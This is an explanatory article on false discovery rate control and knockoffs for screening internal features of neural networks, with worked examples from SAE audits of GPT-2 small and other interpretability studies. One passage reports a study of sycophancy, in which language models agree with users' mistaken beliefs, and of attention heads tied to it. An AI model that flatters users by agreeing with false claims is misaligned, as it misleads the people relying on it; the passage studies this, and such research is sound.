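# False discovery rate control and knockoffs for finding which internal features of a neural network matter

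## Why screening thousands of internal features produces false findings

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks. A large network contains many thousands of internal quantities, and anyone who searches all of them for the ones tied to some behaviour will find apparent matches by chance alone. False discovery rate control is a set of statistical methods that limit the expected share of false findings among the results a researcher declares significant. Geneticists and brain-imaging researchers, who also test many hypotheses at once, already rely on it. The best-known method, the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure of 1995, sets a cut-off on a sorted list of p-values. A newer one, model-X knockoffs, compares each candidate with a synthetic copy of itself.

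### What a screen does

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers, layer after layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its value on a given input is its activation. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so a neuron has one activation per token. Single neurons are hard to study because each often responds to several unrelated concepts.

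Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular way around this. An SAE is a second, simpler network trained to reproduce the activations of one layer of the first. It has a single hidden layer, many times wider than the activation vector, and is trained so that only a few hidden units are active at a time. Each hidden unit is called a latent and has a direction in the space of activations. The SAE approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant: x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where b is the constant, the d's are the directions and nearly all of the latent values z are zero. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), for example, used SAEs with 64 latents for every dimension of the activations and a total of 32 latents active at once. SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents.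 Below, "feature" means a neuron, a latent or any other internal quantity that a researcher might screen.

To screen features, a researcher first chooses a response, the variable the features are supposed to relate to. It can be a label on the data, such as whether a film review is positive, or something the model produces, such as the probability it assigns to a certain next word. She runs the model on many inputs and records every feature, usually after reducing the token-level activations to one number per input, such as their average. This gives a table with one row per input, one column per feature, and a column for the response. She then computes a score for each feature, either a correlation or a difference in means, and keeps the features with the strongest scores.

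To decide which scores count as strong, the researcher needs a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the feature's null hypothesis, that it is unrelated to the response, were true. A null feature has at most a 5% chance of producing p ≤ 0.05, which is a tolerable risk when she tests only one feature. Suppose instead that she screens 10,000 features, that 100 of them are related to the response, and that the tests detect all 100. About 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 of the null features also pass. She then has about 595 hits, of which 83% are false, even though every test worked correctly.

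A stricter threshold helps, but by how much depends on something she does not know, namely how many related features there are:

| Threshold on p | Null features expected to pass | False share if 100 features are related | False share if 10 features are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 500 | 83% | 98% |
| 0.001 | about 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.000005 | about 0.05 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The last threshold is the Bonferroni correction, 0.05 divided by 10,000. It makes false hits rare in both cases. But the table is based on the assumption that every related feature still passes, and at a threshold of five in a million, probably only the most strongly related features would.

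### Four quantities for counting errors

Let R be the number of features that a procedure selects and V the number of null features among them. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or zero if the procedure selects nothing. It describes one study, and we can't observe it because V is unknown. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average FDP over imagined repetitions of the study with fresh data. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1. Power is the expected share of the non-null features that the procedure selects.

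In the example at p ≤ 0.05, the FDP is about 0.83, the power is 1 by assumption, and the FWER is almost exactly 1 if the tests are independent. Bonferroni limits the FWER to 5% but reduces power. Since the FDP is never above 1, and is zero whenever V is zero, the FDR cannot exceed the FWER. Controlling only the FDR is therefore a weaker requirement and can allow more discoveries. This trade-off is usually sensible for a screen, because a list of 200 features with ten false positives is still good if each feature will be examined more closely anyway.

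### Related on its own, or related given the rest

"Unrelated to the response" can mean two things. Under the marginal null, the feature is statistically independent of the response, ignoring all other features. Under the conditional null, the feature is independent of the response given all other features, so it adds no information about the response beyond what they provide.

When features are nearly duplicates, a feature can be marginally non-null but conditionally null. Suppose two latents, A and B, are both active on exactly the reviews that contain the word "terrible". Their strengths vary independently of each other for reasons unrelated to the label, and the label depends only on whether the word is present. Each latent is related to the label when tested alone, so both are marginally non-null. But anyone who knows the value of B already knows whether the word is present, so the value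 of A adds no information about the label. The same holds with A and B exchanged. Both are therefore conditionally null, and a perfect conditional test would return neither.

However, a small change in how the features and the label are related can change which features are conditionally null. If the label depended on the exact strength of A, and B were A plus a little noise, then A would be conditionally non-null and B null, however small the noise. If A and B were two noisy readings of one hidden quantity that drives the label, both would generally be non-null, because each would add information about that quantity. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced model-X knockoffs, gives an example in which one of three variables is exactly the difference of the other two and the response depends on the sum of those two. All three are conditionally null,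 but adding any amount of independent noise to the third variable makes the first two non-null.

Marginal tests can also miss features that matter. In another example from the same paper, the two features are fair coin flips, and the response is 1 when exactly one of them comes up 1. The two flips together determine the response, but each alone is independent of it.

Candès and colleagues hold that marginal testing tests the wrong hypothesis when variables are correlated, because variables without any influence count as discoveries if they merely accompany an important one. That seems right for a researcher who wants to know which features carry distinct information. It is less obviously right for someone who needs a working detector of, say, toxic text and does not care whether another latent carries the same information. The null hypothesis determines what counts as a false discovery. A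 marginal screen may return a hundred features of which ninety are associated with the outcome only because they correlate with the other ten, and none of the ninety counts as a false discovery under the marginal null. Neither the marginal null nor the conditional null, which accounts for the other features, concerns what happens to the model's output when someone changes a feature, which takes an intervention to find out.

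### What a bound on the FDR leaves open

The FDR is the average of the false discovery proportion (FDP) over repeated studies, and when features are correlated, the FDP in a single study can be far from that average. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 100 observations of 10,000 features, in which no feature was related to the response. They gave the features correlations like those in real biological data and applied the BH procedure at 5%. It selected nothing in more than 95% of the datasets, but in the others it sometimes selected as many as a fifth of all features, or about 2,000 false findings. The 5% guarantee still held, because with no true relations the FDP is 1 if anything is selected and 0 otherwise, and it was 1 in fewer than 5% of the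 datasets. On real measurements of about 65 metabolites, with the group labels shuffled to remove any true relation, false findings sometimes made up about 85% of the features.

Several hundred hits can all be false positives when features are strongly correlated, because one unlucky sample moves a whole block of features together. Kanduri and colleagues used biological datasets, so their percentages may not carry over to neural networks. But all latents of an SAE are functions of the same activation vector, so independence would be a strange assumption.

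FDR control also does not ensure that the effects it finds are large. With a million independent inputs, a correlation of 0.01 between a feature and the response is about ten standard errors from zero and passes any commonly used threshold. The feature is a true discovery, but it accounts for only 0.01% of the variance of the response, so it is probably useless.

A small p-value also doesn't show that a feature's description is correct. Because SAEs have too many latents to describe by hand, researchers usually show a language model the texts on which a latent is most active and ask it for a description. They can score the description with a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges from the description whether the latent is active on those tokens. Heap and colleagues tested whether such scores can distinguish a trained network from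 an untrained one. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with weights replaced by random numbers. They scored 100 latents from each SAE.

In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar label scores, and only a control that replaced each token with fresh noise scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful, whereas those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A random network's activations still carry information about the current word, so "active on the word *serendipitous*" may be an accurate label for one of its latents. A good label score is therefore evidence that the description fits the activations, but only weak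 evidence that the network learned anything. An FDR procedure uses only the numbers, so a mislabeled latent can pass as easily as a correctly labeled one.

### The dead salmon

The standard cautionary example of screening comes from brain imaging. Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical scan, and the usual analysis tests each one for a change in signal during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance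 alone would put about eight voxels below that threshold, and the customary smoothing of the images correlates the signals of neighbouring voxels, so a cluster is not very surprising. When the team controlled the FDR or the FWER, no voxels passed, even at the lax level of 0.25.

The journal version of the study, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, reports that 193 of 260 papers of this type published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. The joke was aimed at papers like the remaining quarter, which had not.

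Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem, but worse. Their equivalent of the dead salmon is BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found that several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations, also did better than chance on held-out sentences.

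Their proposed remedy is to compare a finding with what the same method yields on networks that cannot have learned the thing in question. The researcher computes a statistic T for the real network, such as the accuracy of a probe, then repeats the whole analysis on B randomised copies. The p-value is (1 + the number of copies whose T is at least as large) / (B + 1). Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks with 20 copies each:

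- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. None of the layers differed significantly from the randomised copies, although the gap widened in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** On 500 sentences from a standard language dataset, only the middle layers of BERT remained significant against the randomised copies, and with much smaller effects than against a simple baseline.
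- **Places.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of place names from activations in a Pythia model of 160 million parameters. Here the copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input, and these already carried some geography. The last layers still beat the copies clearly, with a Z-score of about 25.

The sentiment result doesn't prove that training added nothing. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer had to beat every copy to count as significant. The result does show that "better than guessing" was the wrong standard. The salmon is only a loose analogy here, because its voxels were noise and a correction for multiple comparisons removed them. A randomised BERT still receives the words of the review, and words like "awful" go with bad reviews, so some of its features may be related to the label. Those features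 would then be marginally non-null, and with enough data no FDR procedure ought to remove them. Shuffling the labels tests only whether a feature and the response are related, so a feature can pass that test and still fail a comparison with randomised weights, which tests whether training contributed to the relation.

The number of randomised networks also limits how small a p-value can be, which is a problem for a large screen. Meeting a Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 features would require about 200,000 randomised copies. That many is practical only for randomisations that take little compute, such as randomly rotating the activations of one layer.

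Méloux and colleagues call the removal of dead salmons "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well, because networks contain redundant pathways and many different models fit the same activations. They ask researchers to report all the explanations that fit, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of only the one the method returned. The twin latents A and B are a small example. Each accounts for the label as well as the other, but readers of a list that names only A would not learn that B works too.

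## The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and a screen of 24,576 features in GPT-2 small

Indirect object identification tests whether a language model keeps track of who is who. The prompt names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. After "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to", the right next word is "Anna". GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, completes about four in five of these prompts correctly. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested all 24,576 latents of one SAE to find which ones behave differently when the model gets a prompt wrong.

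### The audit

Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 prompts from four sentence templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects. The model completed 239 correctly and failed on 61. For each prompt, they took the activations entering the ninth of the model's twelve layers (layer 8, counting from zero), passed them through a public SAE, and averaged each latent over the last three tokens. The response variable was whether the model failed.

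For each latent they computed Welch's t-statistic, which compares two group means without assuming that the groups have the same spread:

t = (mean on failures − mean on successes) / √(s²_f/61 + s²_s/239)

Here s²_f and s²_s are the latent's variances among the failures and the successes. They computed a two-sided p-value from t, cautiously using 60 degrees of freedom, one less than the size of the smaller group. They also computed Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. Unlike t, d does not grow with the number of prompts, so it measures the size of the difference rather than the certainty that there is one.

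With an uncorrected cut-off of 0.05, about 1,200 latents could pass by chance alone. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Holm's correction at 5%, and 146 latents remained significant. About 96% of all latents had an effect size d between −0.2 and 0.2, while 105 had an absolute d above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect.

### Correcting ten p-values

The table compares the available corrections on ten tests, sorted by p-value, at an error level of 0.10. Each column gives the threshold that the k-th smallest p-value has to meet.

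| k | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.0111 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.0143 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.0200 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
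| 8 | 0.35 | 0.010 | 0.0333 | 0.08 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.09 | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.1000 | 0.10 | 0.0341 |
| **Selected** | | **2** | **3** | **6** | **1** |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.10/10 and keeps two.

Holm starts at the smallest p-value and compares the k-th with 0.10/(10 − k + 1). It stops at the first failure, which is 0.041, and keeps the three before it. Like Bonferroni, Holm limits the FWER. Suppose m₀ of the features are null. When Holm reaches the first null on the sorted list, at least m₀ features remain, including that one, so the threshold is at most 0.10/m₀. Holm can make a mistake only if some null has a p-value below that, and the chance of this is at most m₀ × 0.10/m₀ = 0.10. The argument doesn't use independence, so Holm is valid however the features are correlated. It also never selects fewer features than Bonferroni.

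BH starts from the largest p-value instead. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with kq/m, where q is the chosen FDR level and m is the number of tests, and finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold. The four largest p-values, 0.90, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.21, all exceed their thresholds. The sixth smallest, 0.058, is below its threshold of 0.06, so BH selects the six smallest. These include 0.041, even though it exceeds its own threshold of 0.04.

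This makes sense if the rule is read as an estimate. If all ten features were null, a cut-off of 0.058 would let through 10 × 0.058 = 0.58 of them on average. Six features pass, so at most about 0.58/6 = 9.7% of the selections should be false, which is within q = 10%. A cut-off of 0.041 gives 0.41/4 = 10.3%, which is slightly too high. BH uses the largest cut-off for which this estimate stays within q. On a short list with many small p-values, it can be very lenient. Here, keeping every feature with a p-value below 0.10, without any correction, would have selected the same six.

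The last column is a stricter version of BH for features that depend on one another in unknown ways, and it keeps only one.

In the audit, m is 24,576 and the thresholds are much further apart. Bonferroni's threshold at 5% is about two in a million, which corresponds to a t of about 5.3. Holm's is almost the same, because removing 146 features from a list of 24,576 changes very little. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, a review of such methods, notes that BH uses the Bonferroni threshold only for the first feature. For the 146th, BH's threshold is 146 times as large, about 0.0003, so a t of about 3.8 is enough. At the same level, BH always selects everything that Holm selects, so it would have returned at least 146 features. Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report how many more it would have returned.

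They prefer Holm because a person reads every significant latent against its published description, so they would rather have a stricter error rate than a longer list. Holm seems a defensible choice here. Close reading can catch the occasional false positive, which could justify a less strict error rate, but it is weak protection because a person can invent a plausible story for a random latent. The correlations among the latents also strengthen the case for Holm.

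### Why BH limits the FDR

When the p-values are independent, a short argument shows that BH controls the FDR. Let R be the number of features that BH selects. Each selected null feature adds 1/R to the FDP, and every other feature adds nothing. The FDR is the average FDP, so it equals the sum, over all null features, of the average amount each one adds.

For a null feature i, let Rᵢ be the number of features BH would select if i's p-value were set to zero and the others were unchanged. If BH already selects i, this change doesn't affect the number selected, R, because i's p-value was already below the cut-off, so R = Rᵢ. Feature i is selected exactly when its real p-value is at most qRᵢ/m.

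Rᵢ depends only on the other p-values. Under independence these carry no information about pᵢ, so the probability that pᵢ falls below qRᵢ/m is at most qRᵢ/m. When it does, feature i adds 1/Rᵢ. On average it adds at most

(qRᵢ/m) × (1/Rᵢ) = q/m

The number of selections cancels, so with m₀ null features among the m tested, the FDR is at most q × m₀/m, which is never more than q. If half the features are related to the response, BH at 10% holds the FDR to 5%. Some later methods estimate m₀/m from the data so that they can use the full 10%.

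### One word behind the survivors

Latent 17,491 had the largest effect in the audit, with d = 2.93 and t = 11.4. Its average activation was 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, its automatically written description is about cryptographic keys and has a label score of 96 out of 100.

One of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys". The latent was active on 42 failures and three successes, and the corpus has exactly 45 prompts with "the keys". The model failed 42 of those 45 prompts and 19 of the other 255, or 7.5%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that the word activates a direction for cryptographic keys, which then disrupts the model's handling of names. They tested this explanation in three ways.

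They began by ablating the latent, subtracting its contribution from the activations at every token of the 45 prompts. If the latent caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. They offer several explanations, which this result can't distinguish: the error may arise in an earlier layer, several latents may cause it together, or the latent may respond to the word without contributing to the error.

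They next made a comparison with the raw activations by training a logistic regression to predict failure and measuring its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Latent 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| Top 10 latents | 0.837 |
| Top 50 latents | 0.920 |
| Top 100 latents | 0.927 |
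| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| The 768 raw activations | 0.929 |

The SAE made the signal easier to name but did not improve predictions of failure. The comparison may even slightly overstate how well the smaller sets of latents predict failure, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi appear to have ranked the latents on all 300 prompts before holding any out.

The first row also allows a check that needs no neural network. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" catches 42 of 61 failures and wrongly flags 3 of 239 successes. Its AUC is (1 + 42/61 − 3/239)/2 = 0.838, and the best of the 24,576 latents did no better.

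They repeated the audit with five random seeds for generating the prompts. The model failed on between 75% and 93.3% of the "keys" prompts every time, so the effect held across seeds, though the original seed gave the most extreme result. But latent 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. In the other four, the top latent was 7,536 (twice), 10,960 or 19,149, all of which were among the top five in the original run. The ten strongest latents had a d between 2.66 and 2.93, and adding the other nine to the classifier gave no improvement over using the first alone. For this response, they look like near-duplicates, and which one ranks first is mostly chance.

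When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the "keys" prompts and ran the screen again, only five latents passed the Holm correction. Some of that drop is due to lost power, since with 19 failures left, a latent needs a t of about 6.9 to pass, up from 5.3. But the largest d also fell, from 2.93 to about 1.4, so most of the original signal probably came from that word.

The correction worked as it should. Latent 17,491 is associated with failure on prompts from this generator, so it is a true discovery under the marginal null, and BH or Bonferroni would have returned it too. The mistake was to treat a fact about one word as a fact about the task. Computing a p-value from 300 prompts means counting each prompt as independent evidence, which is correct for a claim about this generator. For a claim about how GPT-2 small handles such sentences in general, the relevant sample size is closer to eight, the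 number of objects, and one of those objects gave unusual results.

### When features are correlated

One step of the proof above assumed independence, meaning that the other p-values carry no information about pᵢ. This assumption cannot hold in an SAE, because ten latents that are all active on "keys" have correlated p-values.

BH still controls the FDR under positive regression dependence, which roughly means that when a null feature's p-value is higher, the other p-values do not tend to be lower. A false hit then tends to occur alongside other small p-values, so R is large when the feature is selected, and the false hit adds only a small 1/R to the FDP. One-sided tests on normally distributed scores meet the condition if no two scores are negatively correlated. The audit used two-sided tests, and two latents that divide similar words between them may well be negatively correlated. The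 condition is therefore plausible for SAE latents at best, and nobody has proved that it holds.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's version of BH works under any dependence between the p-values because it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The sum comes from a worst-case bound. A null feature's p-value lies between (k − 1)q/m and kq/m with probability of about q/m. When it does, BH can select the feature only if it selects at least k features in total, so the feature adds at most 1/k to the false discovery proportion. Summing over k bounds each null feature's expected contribution by (q/m)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), whatever the dependence. Dividing q by the sum beforehand restores the guarantee.

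For ten tests the sum is 2.9, and for 24,576 tests it is about 10.7, so Benjamini-Yekutieli at 5% is the same here as BH at about 0.47%. This is much stricter than BH at 5%, and it protects against a worst case that real features probably never come close to. It is still much less strict than Bonferroni, and at the 146th feature its threshold is nearly 14 times as large. Another way to avoid assumptions about dependence is to replace p-values with e-values and use a procedure called e-BH, as one of the later case studies does.

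#### Blocks of duplicates

Even when BH is valid, it controls only the average proportion of false discoveries across studies. Kanduri and colleagues showed how far the proportion in a single study can be from that average when no feature is related to the response. Single studies can also differ from the average when some features are related to the response, and a constructed example lets us compute by how much.

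Suppose a screen has 1,000 features. One hundred are truly related to the response and have p-values close to zero. The other 900 are null and form nine independent blocks of 100 exact copies. The researcher applies BH at 10%. Applying the proof above to whole blocks gives an FDR of exactly 9%, the same as for 900 independent nulls. With independent nulls, the FDP would be between about 3% and 15% in most studies. With blocks, it is zero in 83% of studies and at least 50% in the other 17%, because at least one whole block passes.

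A researcher who runs one study can't tell from the list which kind it was, but she can check whether the selected features fall into a few tightly correlated groups. If they do, the number of selections is a poor guide to the number of independent findings, and the features in each group will probably be true or false discoveries together. Repeating the screen on new prompts, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi did with their five seeds, is a good test of which groups hold up.

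Duplicates also change how strict the rules are. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* notes that if two of the methods being compared are really the same, including both adds no information but makes Holm's threshold stricter than necessary. Holm therefore loses some power when an SAE splits one concept over a hundred latents.

With BH, duplicates can make the threshold more lenient, and for interpretability that may be the greater problem. Suppose that all 146 survivors of the audit reflected the single word "keys" and that the other 24,430 latents were independent nulls. At 5%, BH would count the 146 as discoveries and relax its cut-off to about 0.0003, which would let through about eight null latents. Eight false latents among 154 is about 5%, the rate BH allows. But a reader who groups the latents by meaning would see nine findings, eight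 of them false. Holm would very probably return only the one real finding. When a person will interpret the survivors one by one, this difference is a better argument for Holm than the one in the paper.

Neither rule can show whether the 146 latents amount to one finding. That requires testing what each latent adds once the others are known, which knockoffs are designed to do.

### Which tests to count

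In all these formulas, m is the number of tests in the family, the set of tests corrected together. The formulas don't determine which tests belong in the family. The guarantee applies only to the family, so the meaning of the corrected result depends on which tests are included.

The usual mistake is to test many components but correct only for the few with the smallest p-values. Suppose a researcher tests 5,120 components of a model, none of which matters, and puts the 18 smallest p-values in a table. The largest of those 18 will be around 0.0035. If she applies BH at 5% to the table alone, with m = 18, it will almost certainly select all 18, and all of them will be false discoveries. If she applies it to all the p-values, with m = 5,120, and the tests are independent, it will select nothing in at least 95% of such studies.

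The audit is sound in this respect, because its family contains all 24,576 latents. The same release has SAEs for the other layers of GPT-2 small. If Moghadasi and Ghaderi had tried all twelve layers and reported the most striking result, the family should have been about 295,000 latents. Their reasons for choosing layer 8 did not depend on the results. Earlier work places the relevant parts of the model in the later layers, and the latents of layer 8 have good descriptions. Making a family smaller is also legitimate, as long as the response does not influence the decision. Many latents are never active on a narrow set of prompts, and a researcher can drop those before testing.

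*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) applies BH to a much smaller family, a grid of 18 tests, and reports that 14 are significant at 5%. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. It studies attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another, in models that have between 208 and 5,120 of them. The bad example above has the same combination of numbers, so it matters how the heads in the grid were selected.

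They did not get there through p-values. Pandey scored each head by how much its output differs between prompts in which the user states a wrong answer and prompts in which the user states the right one. A second score did the same for true and false statements, with different factual content. With N heads in the model, Pandey took the top √N on each score and kept those on both lists, such as 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 57 in Llama-3.1-70B. The grid then tests interventions on six models, three for each:

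- **Mean-ablation** replaces the outputs of all the shared heads with their averages.
- **Activation patching** copies the heads' activations from prompts with a right answer into runs with a wrong one.
- **Projection ablation** removes the direction associated with sycophancy from the activations. As Pandey describes it, this acts on the model's activations as a whole and not on the chosen heads.

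Each test measures whether an intervention changes how readily the model agrees. The choice of heads did not depend on the outcome of these tests, so 18 is a fair count of the tests for this question. BH limits the expected share of false claims of the form "this intervention on this model has an effect". It does not limit the share of the 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that play no part in sycophancy, because no head in the grid is tested individually. Pandey did patch heads one at a time in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The top 15 heads for the two tasks again overlapped more than chance would predict, although in Llama-3.1-8B they shared only three.

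The grid also leaves out Mistral-7B, although Pandey ran interventions on it too. Those interventions had strong effects, so the omission probably did not make the results look better. Two of the four tests that failed were on a model that already agreed with every wrong answer, so the intervention could not raise its rate of agreement. The other two were mean-ablations in 70-billion-parameter models. The adjusted p-values in the paper imply that Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Yekutieli would each have kept 12 of the 18 cells. With so few tests, the choice of correction matters much less than the choice of which tests to include in the family.

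### How many prompts

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest scaling their audit up to 50,000 prompts, which would make it statistically more powerful. It would also change what a significant result means. If a latent has the same spread on failures and successes, t is roughly d multiplied by the square root of n_f × n_s/n, where n is the number of prompts and n_f and n_s are the numbers of failures and successes. The smallest d that passes therefore shrinks as prompts are added. With the audit's failure rate and 24,576 latents, it works out as follows:

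| Prompts | Smallest d that passes p ≤ 0.05 | Smallest d that passes Bonferroni at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With 300 prompts, the correction determines whether moderate differences are significant, and many real differences will be missed. With 50,000, a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation is significant even under Bonferroni. The activations depend on every word of the prompt, so few of the latents that ever activate are likely to have a true d of exactly zero. With enough prompts, any of the rules could therefore correctly identify a good part of the dictionary as significant.

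A better safeguard at that scale is to put a minimum effect into the null hypothesis, so that the test checks whether the difference is larger than some margin rather than whether it is zero. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, tried both versions on two hand-built networks, with seven and eight internal neurons, that sort points of a plane into four quadrants. Bleher's method shifts the input until a chosen neuron, or group of neurons, is silent, and then tests over a sample of inputs whether another neuron's activation has changed by more than the margin. Each significant change counts as a link.

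Without a margin, each of the eight combinations of network and quadrant produced 28 to 90 links, and in two of them the number was still growing when the sample increased from 256 to 512 inputs. With a margin, each combination produced 6 to 16 links. At 512 inputs, margins of 0.001 and 0.2 standard deviations gave the same set of links.

At Bleher's standard settings, BH, Benjamini-Yekutieli, Bonferroni and no correction also gave identical links in all eight cases, because the p-values of real and absent links differed by several orders of magnitude and every threshold fell between them. Bleher then chose Bonferroni for the main experiments because it was the strictest of the four. Tests that silence the same neuron depend on one another in an unknown way, so BH's guarantee may not hold, but Bonferroni's holds under any dependence.

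A sample can also be too small for any result to survive correction. Bleher used a signed-rank test, which cannot give a p-value below 2⁻ᴮ with B inputs. With eight inputs, no links passed the Bonferroni correction, and at least 13 inputs are needed for any to pass. Elsewhere in the study, the correction occasionally removed links.

These networks are a very easy case. Bleher never had to correct for more than 104 tests at once, the inputs had two coordinates, and each link was clearly present or absent. The audit of GPT-2 small had 24,576 tests, 61 failures, and latents whose effects ranged gradually from large to none. Data like that has no gap between large and small effects where the thresholds could fall, so the length of the list depends on which rule the researcher picks.

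## How model-X knockoffs work, and their use on Crohn's disease data

Suppose a response depends only on latent A, and latent B has a correlation of 0.8 with A. If A's correlation with the response is 0.3, B's will be about 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. That is about four standard errors from zero with 300 inputs and about 17 with 5,000. A marginal test will therefore find B, and more data makes this more certain. BH can't remove B, because B is a true discovery under the marginal null. Separating the two latents requires testing the conditional null.

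The obvious approach is to fit one regression on all features and apply BH to the p-values of the coefficients. These p-values are exact if the response is a weighted sum of the features plus Gaussian noise and there are more observations than features, but they can be badly wrong in other settings. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression, the standard model for a yes-or-no response, with 500 observations of 200 features. A null feature should have a p-value below 0.001 in one of every thousand datasets, but this happened in 15 to 23 of every thousand. The usual p-values don't exist when there are more features than observations, as in the audit of GPT-2 small, which had 24,576 latents and 300 prompts.

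Knockoffs do not require p-values. The researcher makes a synthetic copy of every feature and fits one model to the originals and copies together. The copies serve as negative controls because they resemble the real features but provide no additional information about the response. There is no reason to select a feature that is no more useful to the model than its copy.

### Why shuffled copies fail

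A simple way to make such copies is to shuffle the rows of the feature table. The shuffled features keep their correlations with one another but lose any relation to the response. Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, tested this on simulated data with 300 observations of 100 features. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3, and the response depended on the first 30 features. At a target FDR of 20%, the actual FDR was 45.6% with shuffled copies and 12.3% with knockoffs.

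The 70 null features looked useful because they were correlated with the 30 features that mattered. Shuffling removed this correlation, so their copies looked useless, and a null feature scored higher than its copy much more often than it scored lower. For a fair comparison, each null feature's copy must be as strongly correlated with the features that matter as the null feature itself is.

Barber and Candès built copies with this property by treating the feature table as fixed numbers, a method now called fixed-X knockoffs. Its guarantee holds only when the response is linear in the features, with Gaussian noise of constant variance. The method also needs at least as many observations as features. The basic construction needs twice as many, so the audit would have needed 49,152 prompts.

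Within these limits, the method worked well. In a simulation with 3,000 observations of 1,000 independently generated features, 30 of which mattered, knockoff+ with a target false discovery rate of 20% found about 61% of the relevant features. BH on the regression p-values found 49%, and the Benjamini-Yekutieli version found 19%. Barber and Candès also looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to each of 16 drugs. The mutations selected by knockoffs matched independent lists of mutations common in treated patients slightly better than those selected by BH, although the results varied by drug.

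### Two conditions for a valid copy

Candès and colleagues extended the idea to any kind of response and any number of features. In their version, model-X knockoffs, each row of the table is a random draw from some joint distribution of the features. Write X₁, …, Xₚ for the features and X̃₁, …, X̃ₚ for their knockoffs. The knockoffs must meet two conditions:

1. **Exchangeability.** Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged. With three features, for example, (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) must have the same distribution as (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃).
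2. **No use of the response.** Given the real features, the knockoffs carry no further information about the response. This holds automatically if the researcher makes them without looking at it.

Shuffled copies meet the second condition but not the first, because swapping X₁ with its shuffled copy destroys the correlation between the first two columns. Exact duplicates of every feature meet both conditions but are useless, because the data give no basis for ranking a feature above its duplicate. A useful knockoff therefore differs from its original as much as exchangeability allows.

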